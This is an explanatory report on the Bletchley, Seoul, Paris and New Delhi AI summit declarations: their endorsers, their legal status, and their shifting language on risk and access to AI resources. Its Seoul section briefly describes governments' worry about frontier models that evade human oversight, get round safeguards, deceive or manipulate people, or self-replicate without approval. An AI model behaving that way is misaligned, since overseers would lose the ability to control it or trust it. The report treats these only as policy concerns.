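# International AI summit declarations on reducing risk and sharing AI resources

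## What are the AI summit declarations, and who has agreed to them?

The AI summit declarations are joint statements on artificial intelligence that governments have issued at a series of international meetings since November 2023. The first meeting was at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom, and the next three were in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The next will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, as Swissinfo reported in *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). The declarations address the dangers of advanced AI and the sharing of its benefits, including how poorer countries might get computing power, data and the means to test AI. None is legally binding. Twenty-eight countries endorsed the first declaration, and 90 have endorsed the latest.

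### The main terms

A *summit declaration* is a joint text that leaders or ministers endorse at an international meeting without intending to create legal duties. It is like an agreement among the residents of an apartment building to keep the stairwell quiet after ten. If a resident breaks the agreement, the neighbours will complain, but nobody can take him to court over it.

A *treaty* is a written agreement between states, governed by international law, that binds the states that join it. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty, so a member state that makes nerve gas breaks international law. Lawyers distinguish a treaty from a declaration by what the parties intended, not by its title.

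Declarations are *non-binding instruments*, also called soft law. These are agreed texts that carry political weight but no legal obligation, and they also include guidelines and voluntary codes of conduct. A government *endorses* such a text when it lets its country's name be listed under it. Newspapers usually call this "signing", as do some governments, though there may be no signature.

*Frontier AI* means general-purpose models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of the day. The newest model behind a leading chatbot, which can write software, translate a contract and plan a holiday, qualifies, but a spam filter does not. The standard rises every few months, so a model that met it during the Bletchley meeting falls far short now. The governments at Bletchley also included some specialised systems that could cause harm, which might cover a model built only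 for designing biological molecules.

The remaining terms concern what a country needs to build or run its own AI. Suppose a health ministry in East Africa wants a chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions in Swahili. It needs a *dataset*, an organised body of text, images, speech or measurements for training or testing a model. Here that would be thousands of real questions in Swahili, with answers that midwives have checked. It also needs *compute*, which means the chips, data centres and running time used to train and run AI models. The ministry would probably rent time on specialised chips in somebody else's data centre.

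Before any patient uses the chatbot, the ministry would want a *testbed*, a controlled setting with tools and reference tasks for trying out an AI system before or during its use. Nurses could put a fixed set of questions to the chatbot while engineers log each wrong answer. If the ministry hopes to manage without foreign consultants next time, it also needs *capacity building*, which is help with skills, institutions and infrastructure so that a country can develop, use and oversee AI itself. This includes scholarships for engineers and training for the officials who will decide whether the chatbot is safe.

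### How the series began

The British government convened the first summit to work out the next steps for developing frontier AI safely, according to its *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Delegations met on 1 and 2 November 2023 and agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on the first day. The government's press release, *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), reports that China and the United States both endorsed it.

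A smaller group met on the second day to discuss testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the participants as representatives of ten countries, the European Union, and ten AI and technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. China was not on that list. The session produced a chair's statement separate from the declaration.

At that point, little was planned beyond two more meetings. South Korea would co-host what the UK government called a "mini virtual summit" within six months, and France would host the next in-person summit a year after Bletchley. Both took place slightly late. The Korean summit, which Britain co-chaired, was bigger than planned, running for two days in May 2024 and producing three documents. The French summit followed in February 2025, fifteen months after Bletchley. India, which had co-chaired in Paris, hosted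 the next summit a year later. Nolan (2026) noted in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that it was the first of the series in the Global South, a loose name for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Each host has chosen its own theme, usually reflected in the event's name. Britain held the "AI Safety Summit". South Korea kept safety as a goal and added innovation and inclusivity, and the ministers' text has a chapter on each. France held the "AI Action Summit" and widened the programme to include jobs, energy use and AI projects in the public interest. India held the "AI Impact Summit" and organised the work under three "Sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "Chakras", or pillars, one of which was democratising AI resources.

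The table below lists the texts. Its last column is based on official lists: for Bletchley, the UK government's text of *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023); for Seoul, the copies in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024); for Paris, the list on the Canadian Prime Minister's website (2025); and for New Delhi, the list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

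| Date | Host | Text | Level | Endorsers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | Bletchley Declaration | Countries attending, no rank given | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024 |
| 21 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair (Seoul) | Seoul Declaration, with the Seoul Statement of Intent as an annex | Leaders | 10 countries and the EU |
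| 22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair (Seoul) | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Ministers | 27 countries and the EU |
| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet | Leaders and other participants | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
| 16–21 February 2026 (text dated 19 February) | India (New Delhi) | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | Participants, no rank given | 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development |

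### Why the counts differ

Press reports and even official pages give slightly different numbers of supporters for most of these texts, nearly always for ordinary reasons.

Twenty-nine countries and the European Union have agreed to the Bletchley declaration, though most accounts still give the original 28 countries. New Zealand joined almost a year after the meeting. The British press release gives the original count in two ways, first as "28 countries" including the EU and then as 28 countries "as well as the EU". The second is right, because the list of those who agreed has 29 entries. A note at the foot of the declaration adds to the confusion by defining "countries" to include international organisations acting within their powers.

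Articles that report ten countries at Seoul and articles that report 27 can both be correct, because the summit produced separate texts for leaders and ministers. The ten countries in the leaders' declaration also met privately, away from the main event, on the second day at Bletchley, and the EU was there both times. The ministers' list of 27 is close to the full Bletchley list, but it leaves out Brazil, China and Ireland and adds Mexico and New Zealand.

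The Paris declaration's list of signatories counts some of them twice. The French presidency published the English text, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February 2025. The English text has 73 numbered signatories. The first 58 entries are countries, but Estonia appears twice, which leaves 57. The other 15 are public bodies (such as the United Nations and the Council of Europe), campaign groups, research institutes and one AI company, Hugging Face. One entry reads "European Commission (and the 27 member states)", although all 27 are already listed individually.

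The corrected list appears in the French translation, the Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), and in the Canadian copy. It replaces the second Estonia with Cambodia and reduces the organisations from 15 to two, the European Union and the African Union Commission. It names 58 different countries, which matches the figure that The Brussels Times gave in *Paris Summit* (2025) and many others repeated. The original list reached 58 only because a typing error included Estonia twice.

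Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a higher total of 61 countries plus the EU and the African Union Commission, and HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* gives 64 signatories in all. These figures are higher probably because a few more governments joined after the summit, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley declaration. Participants came to Paris from more than 100 countries, which means many governments had people at the summit but did not sign.

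The number of countries and organisations backing the New Delhi declaration rose for several days. India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, first announced 86 countries and two international organisations, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *India AI Impact Summit* (2026), though its headline counted all 88 as countries. Three days later the government added Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). New India Samachar (2026), an Indian government magazine, still gave the total as 91 in its issue for the second half of March.

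Other official pages show the list at different times. The list in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 entries, because it includes Bangladesh but not yet Costa Rica or Guatemala. The longest list, from India's Ministry of External Affairs, has 92 entries, with Colombia as the extra name. Two of the 92 are organisations: the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor rural areas. That leaves 90 countries, the latest official number. It may not be final, since India kept accepting names after the summit closed.

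### Who is on every list, and who comes and goes

Four of the summit texts were open to a broad group: Bletchley, the Seoul ministers' statement, Paris and New Delhi. Eighteen countries and the EU agreed to all four, or nineteen countries counting New Zealand, which signed Bletchley late. They include Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, as well as Chile, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda and the United Arab Emirates.

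Neither China nor the United States, the two countries with the most powerful AI industries, has endorsed every declaration. China endorsed neither of the Seoul texts. The United States endorsed both but declined to endorse the Paris one, as did the United Kingdom, which had started the series. China and the United States have therefore endorsed the same text only at Bletchley and in New Delhi.

The New Delhi text drew endorsements from governments that had not joined earlier declarations. Its list includes Russia, Iran and Cuba, alongside Israel and Ukraine. The number of African countries endorsing the declarations also grew, from three at Bletchley (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) to seven in Paris and twelve in New Delhi. But Nigeria, which had endorsed every earlier broad text, and South Africa, which had endorsed the Paris statement, are not on the New Delhi list. Of the 58 countries on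 the corrected Paris list, 51 also endorsed the New Delhi text.

The longer list doesn't prove deeper agreement, because the ninety governments may share a view of AI or may only have found a text that none of them objected to.

### Other texts, and the limit to civil uses

Outside the summits, the UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions on AI, and UN members agreed in the Global Digital Compact of 2024 to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The first Dialogue opened in Geneva in July 2026 and drew several thousand people from more than 170 countries, as La Télé reported in *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). None of the summits has involved nearly as many countries.

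Smaller groups also issue their own statements on AI. They include the G7 (rich democracies), the G20 (large economies), BRICS (emerging powers) and APEC (economies around the Pacific). The African Union has a continental AI strategy. Many governments belong to several of these bodies, so they endorse overlapping statements in the same year.

Military AI has a separate series of meetings. The first, in The Hague in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, ended in a non-binding call to action. A footnote in the Élysée text of the Paris statement limits the statement to "civil applications and use of AI only" and presents this as the practice of the earlier summits. That may well have been the practice, but the Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi texts contain no such sentence. The copy of the Paris statement on the Canadian prime minister's website lacks the footnote.

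## How can one tell what a declaration commits its signatories to?

A declaration's commitments depend on whether it is legally binding and on what its text promises. These are separate questions, because a government can make a precise promise in a text without legal force, and a treaty can contain passages that create no obligations. As an example of such passages, the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that works on codifying international law, cites a June 2024 security agreement between the United States and Ukraine, which has an annex stating that the annex itself creates no rights or obligations.

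### The legal test

The usual definition of a treaty, from Article 2 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation". A document's name therefore does not determine whether it is a treaty.

States made the summit declarations in writing, so the remaining question is whether international law governs them. It governs an agreement when the states intend to create legal rights and duties. The definition of a treaty does not mention intention, but the International Law Commission notes that the drafting history shows it is required.

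A document's title is not a reliable guide to whether it is legally binding. According to the UN's glossary of treaty terms, states often choose the word "declaration" to state aspirations without binding themselves, as in the 1992 Rio Declaration, but some declarations are treaties. The International Court of Justice, which settles legal disputes between states, held that the Maroua Declaration, in which Cameroon and Nigeria had drawn a boundary, was a treaty. Gabon later relied on a document headed "Convention" about its borders with Equatorial Guinea, but the International Court of Justice (2025) held by fourteen votes to one that it was not a treaty. Neither country had ever given effect to it, and the court took their decades of negotiation as a strong sign that they had never thought themselves bound.

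Two older judgments show how the judges look for intention. The first concerned the continental shelf, the seabed beyond the coast, in the Aegean Sea. The prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels on 31 May 1975 and gave the press an unsigned joint communiqué recording their decision that the Court should resolve the shelf question. Greece went to the Court alone the next year and argued that "decided" expressed a commitment. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was not an agreement under international law.

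The International Court of Justice (1978) knew of no rule that stops a communiqué from being a binding agreement, so Turkey's point about form did not settle the question. The Court did not treat Greece's point about the verb as decisive either. It looked at the actual terms and the circumstances, including the diplomatic notes of the preceding months. Those notes showed that Turkey had only ever offered to go to court jointly, after talks and under a special agreement listing the issues. In the communiqué, the two countries also brought forward a meeting of experts on the shelf, which fits badly with the idea that either could sue at once. The Court found by twelve votes to two that it had no jurisdiction.

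The second case, the International Court of Justice's *Maritime Delimitation and Territorial Questions between Qatar and Bahrain* (1994), reached the opposite result. In December 1990 the foreign ministers of Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. The minutes reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to broker a solution, and set out how the dispute could go to the Court after that. Qatar filed its case in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were only a record of talks. Its foreign minister added that he had been ready to sign only a "political understanding", since Bahrain's constitution required a law before any treaty on territory could take effect.

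Fifteen of the sixteen judges rejected this. They held that the minutes created rights and obligations because they listed commitments that the governments had accepted, some for immediate application. The judges saw no need to ask what the minister had privately meant. It also did not matter that Qatar had waited six months before applying to register the minutes with the United Nations.

Intention here means what an outsider can infer from the text and the events around it. A minister who signs a list of firm commitments cannot turn it into a political gesture afterwards. The Court later set out the test more fully in a 2018 case between Bolivia and Chile, where it looked for an intention to be bound in the terms, the subject matter and the conditions of the negotiations, and was ready to examine all the evidence. According to Fietta's *The ICJ rules on land and maritime dispute*, a law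 firm's summary of the 2025 judgment, the Court drew the requirement of intention from customary law. Customary law also applies to countries that never joined the Vienna Convention, including France, India and the United States.

The newest version is a set of five draft conclusions, which Fife (2026) presented in *Non-legally binding international agreements* to the International Law Commission in June 2026 on behalf of its drafting committee. Under these conclusions, lawyers should weigh all the evidence together, case by case. A statement in the agreement that it is not binding is "normally sufficient", but other provisions could contradict it.

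### Applying the test to the summit texts

At least four of the summit texts do not state their own legal status. Three are the Seoul documents, which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces in full. The fourth is the New Delhi declaration, which, in the copy from the Embassy of India, Belgrade, uses the word "non-binding" only for other things, such as a charter and a set of guidelines.

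Vocabulary is a good first clue to whether a declaration is binding. According to a table on the Council of Europe's website, British drafters use "shall", "parties" and "obligations" in treaties, but "will", "participants" and "commitments" in non-binding texts. Aust (2013) gives the same pairs in *Engelsk traktat- og MOU-terminologi*, a list that the Danish foreign ministry reproduces from his book on treaty law. The United States gives its negotiators similar advice, suggesting "should", "intend to" or "expect to" for non-binding texts.

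The summit declarations are worded like non-treaty documents. The Seoul leaders' declaration refers to "the participants to this Declaration", and the New Delhi declaration also uses "participants" where a treaty would use "parties". Neither uses the word "shall", sets a date of entry into force, asks for ratification or includes a procedure for disputes. India also kept adding names for days after its summit closed, which is consistent with a non-treaty document but would prove little by itself.

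It seems very unlikely that a court would surprise signatories by treating a summit declaration as binding, as it surprised Bahrain with the Doha minutes. Those minutes named a court, a month and an agreed formula for the dispute, and hardly any summit clause is that definite. The Seoul ministers do mention some legal duties, such as those under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but these come from the convention and would exist without the summit.

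### A ladder of verbs

No clause in these texts is legally binding, so the differences between clauses lie in their wording. The verbs below are listed firmest first. There is no official scale of diplomatic verbs, but this order is a reasonable reading of ordinary usage.

| Verbs | What a government does by using them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| commit, resolve | Announces a decision | Seoul ministers "resolve to work together" on future scientific reports about AI risk |
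| will, plan, intend | States what it expects to do | Seoul leaders "intend to coordinate" their work on AI safety |
| aim, seek, strive | Offers effort without promising a result | Seoul leaders "aim to strengthen" cooperation on AI governance |
| encourage, call for | Asks for action, often by somebody else | Seoul ministers "encourage" AI developers to consider their energy use |
| recognise, acknowledge | States a belief | New Delhi participants "recognize the importance" of security in AI systems |
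| note, take note | Records that something exists, without joining it | New Delhi participants "take note" of a playbook on training workers |

The strongest wording governments use in the Seoul and New Delhi texts is "we are committed to", never "we commit to". The phrase used is weaker than it looks because it describes an attitude rather than a new decision. The Seoul ministers use that phrase four times.

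The object of a verb also matters more than the verb itself. The Seoul ministers "recognize our role to establish frameworks" for managing the risks of frontier models in their own countries. "Recognize" is a weak verb, but the ministers are acknowledging that a specific job is theirs, and voters could hold them to it. A strong verb can commit signatories to very little if its object is vague. In their Statement of Intent, the Seoul leaders "express our shared intent to take steps toward fostering" a common scientific understanding of AI safety, which they could fulfill by taking one small step.

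Hedges also limit what a declaration commits its signatories to. The Seoul ministers plan to share evaluation datasets "as appropriate", and each government decides for itself what is appropriate. That hedge is defensible, because a developer who obtains a test set can train a model on the answers. Other hedges are broader. The Bletchley declaration allows for approaches that differ with "national circumstances", which could excuse almost any difference, and the New Delhi declaration includes the phrase "while respecting national sovereignty". The phrase "may include" is easier to miss. The Seoul leaders' Statement of Intent lists useful steps, such as monitoring AI incidents and sharing information about models, but introduces them with "These steps may include", so a government that took none of them would still have kept to the text.

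### Five questions for any clause

A reader can mostly work out what a declaration commits its signatories to by asking five questions of each clause: who will act, what they will do, how strong the verb is, when they will do it by, and how an outsider could check.

A clear commitment might read, "By the end of 2027 each of us will open five per cent of the running time on our public supercomputers to researchers from low-income countries, and publish the hours used." Such a clause would not be law, but it would specify who will act, what they will do, by when, and how others can check.

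The table puts four real clauses through the test.

| Clause | Who acts? | What will they do? | How strong is the verb? | By when? | How could anyone check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: a research network on frontier AI safety | All endorsers together | Support it, in no stated form or amount | Strong: "resolve" | No date | See whether a network exists, though not who helped |
| Seoul ministers: risk thresholds | The endorsing governments, working with companies, researchers and civil society | Identify thresholds and define dangerous capabilities | Middling: "plan", with an "ambition" of developing proposals | Before the Paris summit of February 2025 | Look for the proposals |
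| Seoul ministers: access to "AI-related resources" | The endorsing governments | Support an environment for innovation by easing access, especially for small firms and universities | Fairly strong: "are committed" | No date | Hardly at all, since "resources" has no definition |
| New Delhi: a charter on wider access to AI | Nobody | Nothing beyond noting the charter | Weakest: "take note" | No date | Nothing to check |

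The thresholds clause is the easiest to check, although its verb is only moderately strong. It has a deadline and something like a product, so anyone could look for the proposals in February 2025. But the ministers planned only to "collaborate" with others to identify thresholds, and the date applies to proposals that they had the "ambition" to develop. If no proposals appeared, a defender could say that the collaboration took place and the ambition was sincere, though most readers of the clause would expect a document.

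The problem with the Bletchley clause is the word "we". Twenty-eight countries and the EU resolved to support a network, but no single government took on any share of the work. They can all take credit if the network thrives, without any particular government having failed if it doesn't.

The Seoul clause on access is probably the hardest to break, although it sounds the most generous, because its terms are vague. "AI-related resources" might mean chips, datasets, software or even a list of websites. The ministers also promised only an "environment" good for innovation, with easier access as the means, so a finance ministry could meet the promise with a tax credit.

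The charter clause from New Delhi is different in kind, because endorsing the declaration completes it. The governments were asked to notice a document and they noticed it. (What the charter offers is another matter.)

### "Voluntary" ten times over

The caution in the New Delhi text goes well beyond that clause. The text uses "take note" six times, "non-binding" three times, and "voluntary" ten times, including once in the title of a set of principles. The three Seoul documents contain neither "voluntary" nor "non-binding".

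Most of these labels apply to things the summit produced or welcomed, including a collection of security tools, a network of science institutions and some principles for retraining workers. The labels add very little legally, because a government that only takes note of a charter has no duty under it, whatever the charter is called. Their repetition seems meant to keep anyone from later treating one of these projects as a political promise.

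The declaration uses its firmest verb, "committed", only once, near the end, and applies it to aspirations: "We remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations for realizing the benefits of AI". The participants then "look forward to" cooperation that will turn these aspirations into concrete actions, in effect admitting that the actions come later. The only thing they say they "will" do is "work to foster shared understanding" of how AI could serve humanity. It would therefore be wrong to report that 90 countries committed to sharing AI resources.

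Such a declaration may not even count as a non-binding agreement. In 2024, the jurist leading the International Law Commission's study of these agreements proposed starting with those that include an undertaking to do something and leaving out texts that only state facts or positions. Much of the New Delhi declaration states positions.

### What a non-binding text can still do

A non-binding declaration can still matter. The UK Parliament's guide to procedure describes non-binding instruments as political commitments that can be significant and may involve money. The guide also mentions the drawback that the British government need not tell Parliament about them, so members may never debate what ministers have promised.

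Such texts set expectations, partly because drafters copy from each other. In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted a non-binding recommendation on AI, which became the basis for the G20's AI principles. In *What Does AI Success Look Like?*, Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) say that international guidelines of this kind have shaped what people expect of AI and made them more aware of its risks, but they think the lack of legal duties limited the guidelines' practical effect. They offer this as background, not as a finding, and none of the 13 documents they analysed is a summit declaration. But the OECD and G20 texts are closely related to such declarations, so the judgment seems fair.

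A declaration can also assign work to officials. The ministers at Seoul asked their AI safety institutes (government-backed bodies that study and test advanced models) or similar institutions to share best practices and test data. An official there who wants money for joint testing can cite a paragraph her own minister endorsed. Companies and researchers take part in much of this work, but Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that states keep the decisive say over how soft-law commitments are negotiated and carried out. If he is right, a promise that no ministry takes on will probably not be carried out.

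A non-binding agreement can also have legal side effects. According to Fife, members of the drafting committee pointed out that such an agreement can count as evidence of how states understand a treaty they have already joined. It may also have binding effects under a country's own law.

Finally, critics can check whether governments have kept a commitment that requires later action. When the Paris summit opened in February 2025, any journalist could ask the Seoul ministers where their proposals on thresholds were. The New Delhi charter left no such follow-up to ask about, because the governments had done everything the clause required by the time they endorsed it.

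## What have the declarations said about reducing risk?

Governments described the dangers of AI at length at Bletchley and Seoul, gave them one short paragraph in Paris, and did not name any in New Delhi. The word "risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley declaration, 22 times in the Seoul ministers' statement, once in the Paris statement, and never in the New Delhi declaration. A close reading of the texts leads to much the same result as this crude count.

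### Bletchley

The Bletchley declaration, which the UK government published, covers both everyday AI and the most advanced models, known as frontier AI. The governments listed fairness, bias, privacy, transparency and human oversight among the issues that need attention when everyday AI is used in areas such as housing, jobs, education and justice. They called all of these issues "critically important". Most of the remaining text is about frontier AI.

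The governments saw two ways a frontier model could cause serious harm. Somebody could misuse it deliberately, or its developers could fail to control it because it is misaligned, meaning it does not do what people intend. They said they were worried because nobody fully understands what these models can do, which makes their abilities hard to predict. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier models making dangers such as disinformation worse. The declaration gives no detailed examples, but a typical worry in biotechnology is that a model might coach an amateur through making a dangerous virus.

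In the Bletchley Declaration's best-known sentence, the governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". No later summit text goes that far, but the sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't describe a catastrophe. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India, describe Bletchley as a conversation about "existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival. That may be fair to the talk around the summit, but the declaration contains neither "existential" nor "extinction". Its wording is milder than that of a one-sentence public letter on the risk of extinction from AI, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had endorsed five months earlier, as Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman recount in *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025).

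Even so, some researchers were pleased. On the day of the declaration's release, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) wrote in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* that it showed an international consensus on the significant risks of frontier AI.

The governments then set a two-part agenda. First, they would identify the safety risks that worry them all and build a shared scientific understanding of those risks, keeping it current as the models improved. Second, each country would develop its own policies based on those risks, including more openness from companies, better ways to test models, and more expertise inside government. Letting each country set its own rules is sensible when the countries are as different as China and the United States.

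The governments left much of the work to companies. They affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and named testing and evaluations as ways to meet it. They also encouraged developers to be open about their plans to measure, monitor and reduce harmful capabilities. They did not say what should happen to a developer that ignored these expectations. Shortly before the summit, Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, said that companies should not be "marking their own homework", but in the same speech he ruled out rushing to regulate.

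### Seoul

Six months later, the ministers at Seoul described two kinds of severe risk in a statement that the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources reproduces.

One risk is a model that could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons. The word "meaningfully" excludes a model that only repeats a school chemistry textbook, which gives a terrorist no real help. The other risk is a model that could evade human oversight. It might get round its safeguards, manipulate or deceive people, or copy and adapt itself without explicit human approval.

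For weapons, the ministers wrote only of a model's capability, but for oversight they wrote of "capability or propensity". A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. A model that can deceive its testers when asked is worrying, and one that does so unprompted is probably more worrying.

The list is narrower than Bletchley's in some ways. It leaves out cyberattacks, although cybersecurity had come first among the governments' special concerns in 2023. It covers help to terrorists and criminals but not to governments with weapons programmes, and the ministers pointed to existing treaties for those. They did not present the list as complete.

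They also suggested that people assessing a model could consider its capabilities, limitations and propensities, its safeguards and how well these withstand attack, and its foreseeable uses and misuses. Assessors may also look at its reach and the setting in which people use it, including any larger system it belongs to. By these criteria, a model could pose a serious risk as a free download but only a small one inside a hospital's closed network.

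The most ambitious item was the plan for risk thresholds, and the ministers hoped to have proposals for them before the Paris summit. A threshold is the point at which a model's risks would be severe "absent appropriate mitigations", so it applies to the model without its safeguards. For example, if tests showed that a model with its filters switched off could guide a chemistry graduate through making nerve gas, it would be over the threshold. Its release would then depend on whether the filters were good enough.

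Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, said in the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* that companies would set the level of risk beyond which they would not release a model, and that governments would work together to define where risks become severe.

The ministers also accepted an "increasing role" in promoting credible outside testing of frontier models developed in their own countries. In practice, this concerns the few countries with such developers. One of them, China, took part in the Seoul discussions but did not endorse the statement.

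The leaders' main contribution was on safety science. The Statement of Intent says that safety policy needs a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". "Reproducible" means that a second laboratory running the same test should get the same result. The leaders intended to guide their policies with shared assessments such as the International AI Safety Report, a research review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and hoped to build an international network for safety science. Their declaration separately noted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, under which 16 companies promised to publish how they would measure and manage the risks of their models.

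### Paris

The Paris statement, published by the Élysée, has one three-sentence paragraph on "Trust and Safety". In it, the participants agree that benefiting from AI depends on trust and safety, praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits, and note the voluntary commitments launched there. They also promise to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity" and to continue working on transparency.

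Information integrity, which covers problems such as deepfakes and disinformation, is the only issue the participants called a risk in the statement. They did not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or frontier AI, or the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. They raised concerns about energy use, jobs, market concentration and inequality between countries, but they no longer treated the most advanced models as a special source of danger.

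EU officials circulated a draft of the Élysée statement on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened. The draft has the same three sentences word for word, so the short paragraph was not the result of a quarrel at the summit.

### New Delhi

The official text of the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the words "risk", "safety", "safe", "harm", "bias", "privacy", "disinformation" or "human rights". Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in the Seoul leaders' declaration, six in the Paris text and none in the New Delhi declaration. Their Bletchley and Paris figures match the total number of times "safe" and "safety" appear in those texts.

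The New Delhi declaration's closest equivalent to a section on risk is headed "Secure and Trusted AI". There the participants recognise the importance of "security in AI systems", "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policy frameworks that "enable innovation while promoting the public interest". The declaration assigns no one a responsibility like those in the earlier texts. At Bletchley, governments gave developers a special responsibility, and at Seoul, ministers accepted responsibility for establishing frameworks to manage risk.

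The change is especially clear in what the governments said about understanding the risks. In 2023 they called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks and of actions to address them". In 2026 they noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The wording is so similar that the drafters may have worked from the 2023 sentence. If so, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects", softened "especially urgent" to "remains important", and dropped the reference to actions.

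Security and safety overlap but differ. Engineers usually use "security" to mean protecting a system from attackers and "safety" to mean protecting people from the system. A medical chatbot that no hacker can break into is secure, but it may still recommend a fatal dose. Governments have recently used "security" more broadly. Britain, for instance, renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute days after the Paris summit, and Singh and colleagues report that such institutes now test models for cyber and biological threats. A generous reader could therefore count the weapons risk raised at Seoul among the "security aspects", but the risk of a model escaping its developers' control is harder to include.

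The wording looks deliberate. According to Singh and colleagues, the summit's working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed an "AI Safety Commons". In the declaration these became "Secure and Trusted AI" and the "Trusted AI Commons". The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, already has the entire section's final wording, so negotiators had settled it at least nine days before the declaration's date.

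The companies' promises changed similarly. In New Delhi thirteen developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use their systems and to test their models better in underrepresented languages and cultures. Testing in more languages can reveal dangers, because a safeguard that works in English may fail in Tamil. But neither promise is about severe risks like those the Seoul ministers described.

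### The Trusted AI Commons

The New Delhi declaration recognises one practical project on risk, the Trusted AI Commons. The participants described it as a platform of technical resources, tools, benchmarks (standard sets of tasks for scoring a model) and best practices that anyone can use and adapt.

CPPR's *India AI Summit*, a commentary from a think tank in Kochi, describes the framework behind it. The Commons would be an open collection of safety resources from many contributors. It would include benchmarks and tools for auditing AI systems, reducing bias, and red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Anyone could use the collection, but its designers had countries with little money and few specialists in mind. CPPR gives the example of a government such as Nigeria's or Tanzania's that wants to know whether an AI system it is buying treats people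 fairly. Its officials could use the shared benchmarks instead of inventing their own tests.

The benchmarks used to evaluate AI might still need to be translated. Abhishek Singh of India's AI Mission, the government's AI programme, said at the summit that evaluators mostly use English-language benchmarks, while India alone has 22 official languages, according to Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network*.

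India hosts a small secretariat for the Commons, an informal steering group meets twice a year, and contributors are volunteers. Governments can adapt the tools to their own rules, and use of them is voluntary. CPPR reports that by February 2026 UNICEF and 22 countries had endorsed the framework, including Brazil, Canada, France, Japan, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. So most of the 90 governments whose declaration recognises the Commons had not endorsed the project itself. Nigeria endorsed the Commons but is not on the declaration's list.

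During the summit, the Commons was still largely a plan. The OECD was inviting developers to submit open-source tools by 31 March 2026, partly to inform the Commons.

CPPR welcomes the idea but worries that a collection of tools will not earn enough public trust without a binding agreement to audit AI systems in use. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing AI Assurance and Civil Society Engagement Following India's AI Impact Summit* similarly argues that countries need social, institutional and legal reforms as well as narrow technical tools. Both criticisms seem right. The Commons also does not cover the decision the Seoul thresholds were meant for, which is whether a developer should release a dangerous model. It can help a health ministry test a chatbot before nurses use it, but it gives that ministry no say in whether a developer abroad releases such a model.

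### Why the language changed

The host's agenda explains much of what each declaration says about risk. Ritchie and colleagues describe how Sunak, who was looking for a global role for Britain after Brexit, met the heads of three leading AI companies in May 2023 and discussed existential risk with them. A month later he announced the Bletchley summit, saying he wanted Britain to be the "geographical home of global AI safety regulation". The French hosts instead wrote in the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* of demystifying AI "in a shift from science fiction to reality". India's stated goal was to turn the conversation towards "demonstrable impact", according to IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*, and Singh and colleagues say that India did not push for safety to appear in the declaration.

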